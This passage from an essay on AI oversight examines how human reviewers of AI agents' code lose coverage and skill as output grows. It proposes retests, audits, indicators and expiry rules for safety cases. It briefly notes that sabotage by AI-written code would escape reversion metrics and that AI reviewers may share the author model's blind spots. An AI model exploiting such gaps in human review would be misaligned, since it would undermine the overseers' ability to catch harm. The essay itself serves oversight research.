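Public software projects show a similar pattern. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on the others. Reviewers would produce roughly these figures if they wrote about as many comments as before but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Fewer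 comments could also mean better code, but Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote this year, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### What the reversion rate can reveal

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly while output doubled. If hurried reviewers were letting many more bad changes into the shared code, one would expect reversions to rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

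A steady reversion rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers are still catching flaws, because developers revert a change only if someone notices the harm, traces it to that change and chooses to undo it rather than patch it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 proposed changes have a serious flaw. At first reviewers stop 15, and developers later notice two of the remaining five and revert them. Then reviewers get busier and stop only ten. Developers are also reading less code by now, so they notice and revert only two of the ten that get through. The reversion rate is the same as before, but the number of undetected flaws has risen from three to eight.

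He and colleagues acknowledge that reversions miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversions would also miss sabotage, since a hidden weakness does not break anything until someone exploits it. A company should therefore treat a rise in reversions as a warning, but take only mild reassurance from a flat rate.

A more reassuring possibility is that the rate stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught whatever the human reviewers no longer did. In that case the credit belongs to the AI reviewers, and the company needs to test whether they miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code.

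### Fading skill and growing workload compared

The two kinds of change affect the credit differently, as an invented example shows. A software company's agents propose 1,000 changes a week, 20 of them harmful. Its reviewers see every change and can stop any they recognise as harmful. They catch 90% of the harmful changes in a certification test, and the safety case requires them to catch at least 80%. Without practice, their detection rate falls by two percentage points a month.

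| Situation | Coverage | Detection | Share caught | Harmful changes per week | Harmful changes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At certification | 100% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| After five months without practice | 100% | 80% | 80% | 20 | 4 |
| Output quadruples, same skill | 25% | 90% | 22.5% | 80 | 62 |
| Both | 25% | 80% | 20% | 80 | 64 |

The detection rate reaches 80% after five months, so the credit lapses then and the company has to retest the reviewers before that. How long before depends partly on how sure the company is of the rate of decline. If the reviewers lost three points a month instead of two, they would reach 80% in a little over three months. Studies of deskilling disagree too much to establish a standard rate, and skills may not decline at a constant rate, so the first few intervals between tests should be short.

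Another reason not to wait is that tests can be far shorter while reviewers are still comfortably above the required catch rate. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that a reviewer's true catch rate is above 80%, and wants a qualified reviewer to have an 80% chance of passing. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors needs a test of roughly 80 seeded errors. One who has slipped to 84% needs nearly 600, because a smaller margin above 80% is harder to establish.

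The rise in output does much more damage, even if the reviewers lose no skill. They still read 1,000 changes a week and stop 18 harmful ones, but another 60 harmful changes now never reach them, so the number getting through rises from two to 62. A retest would not reveal this, because the reviewers would still catch 90% of the harmful changes they see.

They could instead skim all 4,000 changes. That would catch more than carefully reading a quarter of them only if their detection rate stayed above 22.5%. The company would have to measure that rate at the new pace. Or an automatic filter could choose which quarter they read. If the filter put 70% of the harmful changes in that quarter, they would catch 63% of all the harmful changes and miss about 30.

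Hiring four times as many equally good reviewers would bring the catch rate back to 90%, but eight of the 80 harmful changes each week would still get through, up from two. A safety case that reports only the share of errors caught can look unchanged while the harm grows, so it should also give the number of errors likely to remain.

### Methods for keeping a safety case current

Safety engineers have several ways to keep a case up to date, but most were not designed to measure overseers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) said research was still needed on when and how developers should update their cases after deployment.

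*A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) says that most guidance on safety cases concerns a system's design. It proposes marking each place where the design argument depends on what happens in use, and attaching a separate operational argument there. In one example, an insulin pump is safe only if patients use it as expected. The operational argument relies on training and follow-up checks, which take place every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every 12 months for experienced patients. A company could likewise test new code reviewers more often than established ones.

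Fenn and colleagues recognise that a change of staff can undermine evidence that was sound at launch. But their evidence about people is mostly procedures, training and audits. For example, cabin crew have to disarm an aircraft's emergency slides before opening the doors after a normal flight. The evidence that they will is a training manual and a plan for simulated practice, with no record of how often crews get it right.

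**Repeated assessment of the design.** *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) observes that wrong assumptions about how people will interact with a system often lead to breakdowns. Evaluators use two diagrams to expose those assumptions by examining how well the design helps people anticipate and control the system in various scenarios. They repeat the exercise when they update the safety case, and between updates to detect signs that the case needs revision. This could reveal that a new interface hides what an agent has done, but an organisation would still have to test whether its own reviewers notice the agent's errors.

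**Safety performance indicators.** UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a closer link between measurements and claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to revise the argument. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch would qualify, with 80% as the threshold in the example above, but the number of merged changes per engineer would not, because it doesn't bear on any safety claim.

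The definition allows for human measures and includes the effectiveness of peer review as an example. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics* goes further for automated trucks, with indicators of how operators respond to alerts, how control passes between them and the truck, and how heavy their workload is. Indicators for code review could include the number of changes per reviewer, the share that no person opened and the share of correct changes that reviewers rejected.

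**Dynamic safety cases** use data from operation to automatically update the confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues and describes a version that uses counts of events in operation to revise earlier probability estimates. This suits equipment that produces a lot of data. With overseers, however, combining old and new results can hide a decline in performance. Suppose reviewers caught 90 of 100 seeded errors at certification and 28 of 40 since. The pooled rate is 84%, which is above the threshold, but the recent rate is only 70%. The company should therefore give recent results more weight or track them separately.

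Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test people directly. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research work and, at short notice, questions the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff have to explain the work's design, how it behaves and why they made the main decisions, without using AI. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, 90 audits would be needed for the same chance.

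Someone who can explain a system may still overlook an error in it, so an audit does not give a detection rate. But it could show that nobody on the team understands the code well enough to recognise a new kind of error, which seeded errors might not show. No developer had tried these audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026.

### What the safety case should specify

*Lessons from External Review* recommends that a case justify how long it will stay valid and explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The reviewers point out that AI developers are working to give models many of the abilities that would undermine the argument, so developers should expect the argument to expire. The same reasoning applies to the claims about people. The table gives illustrative rules for the company in the example.

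| Provision | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | A reviewer's test result counts for three months, or one month for a new reviewer |
| Triggers for an earlier retest | A model update, an unfamiliar kind of work, a month away from reviewing, or a harmful change that nearly got through |
| Workload limit | The team reviews no more than 1,000 changes a week, the load at which it took the test |
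| Named owner | One executive has the authority to stop agents' changes from entering the shared code |
| If the credit lapses | Agents may draft changes, but cannot merge any that affect model training or monitoring, and other changes wait in a queue |

Model updates are the hardest trigger to set. *Transfer Assurance* notes that retraining a model can invalidate its safety case, because engineers may be unable to predict the effect of even small changes in the data. A complete reassessment after every update would be too expensive, so the work should be in proportion to the change. For overseers, that might mean a short test after a minor update and a full one after a major update. However, engineers can misjudge which changes are minor, as Boeing's did with MCAS. A company could guard against this by running the full test after a random sample of "minor" updates.

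Near misses should inform the safety case. A University of York project on AI in healthcare recommends that hospitals review any incident or near miss in which a handover of control from an AI system to a clinician went badly, and consider what it means for the case. It also recommends dry runs where the clinicians work, to check that the hospital can follow its own procedure.

Departures matter as well as updates. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when the expert on an important system leaves, the remaining staff should have two months to show that they understand it if they want to keep changing it. A safety case should be stricter about credit. A successor's detection rate is unknown until they pass the test, so the case should not use the departed expert's rate in the meantime.

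The owner needs to be senior enough to accept a loss of output. In Bodkin and colleagues' scheme, a manager is responsible for correcting a minor failure and an executive for correcting a serious one. Releases that depend on the failed work stop until the failure is corrected. The same restrictions apply if the audit meeting does not take place on time, so a team cannot avoid them by missing the meeting. Reviewers should not face punishment for a poor result, or they will have a reason to hide it.

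When credit lapses, the simplest course is to set the detection rate to zero in the calculation and check whether the rest of the safety case still holds, as nuclear analysts do with operators. If it doesn't, the company has to narrow the system's permissions or slow it down. In the example, cutting the agents' output from 4,000 changes a week back to 1,000 would restore full coverage at once, whereas training new reviewers might take months. Narrower permissions are better if reviewers have lost skill, since slowing the system down doesn't help people who no longer recognise the errors. The company should rehearse both responses, because a fallback that works 90% of the time fails ten times as often as one that works 99% of the time.

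### Will companies waive the rules?

One objection is that all this costs too much and that managers will set it aside when it becomes inconvenient. The tests take fairly little time. If each of 20 reviewers spends five minutes on each of 80 seeded errors every three months, together they spend about ten hours a week, plus the time needed to prepare realistic errors. Stopping work is the expensive part. A company that cuts its changes from 4,000 a week to 1,000 loses three-quarters of its agents' output while its competitors carry on.

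Rasmussen's account predicts that this pressure will affect the rules as much as the work, and the unapproved manual actions at American nuclear plants support that prediction. Those plants had a regulator with legal powers, which AI developers mostly lack.

Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead AI companies to weaken the audits over time. They would rely on independent auditors and published results, and think the strongest protection would be an external mandate that binds all competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access like that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. There are also few qualified auditors and few companies to audit, and an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot that places no binding limits on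 development. The pilot would show whether the audits work, but not whether a company would stop development if an audit required it.

The objection is strongest against rules that allow only two outcomes, full compliance or quiet neglect. Some waivers will be reasonable, for instance when a company has to fix a security flaw overnight and its reviewers' test results expired the day before. A better rule would let the owner keep the system running for a short, fixed time, but without the credit. The company would have to recalculate the risk accordingly, record who approved the waiver and why, and show the record to an outside auditor. In the example, an executive who waived the workload limit would have to sign a statement that about 62 harmful changes a week, rather than two, were likely to get through.
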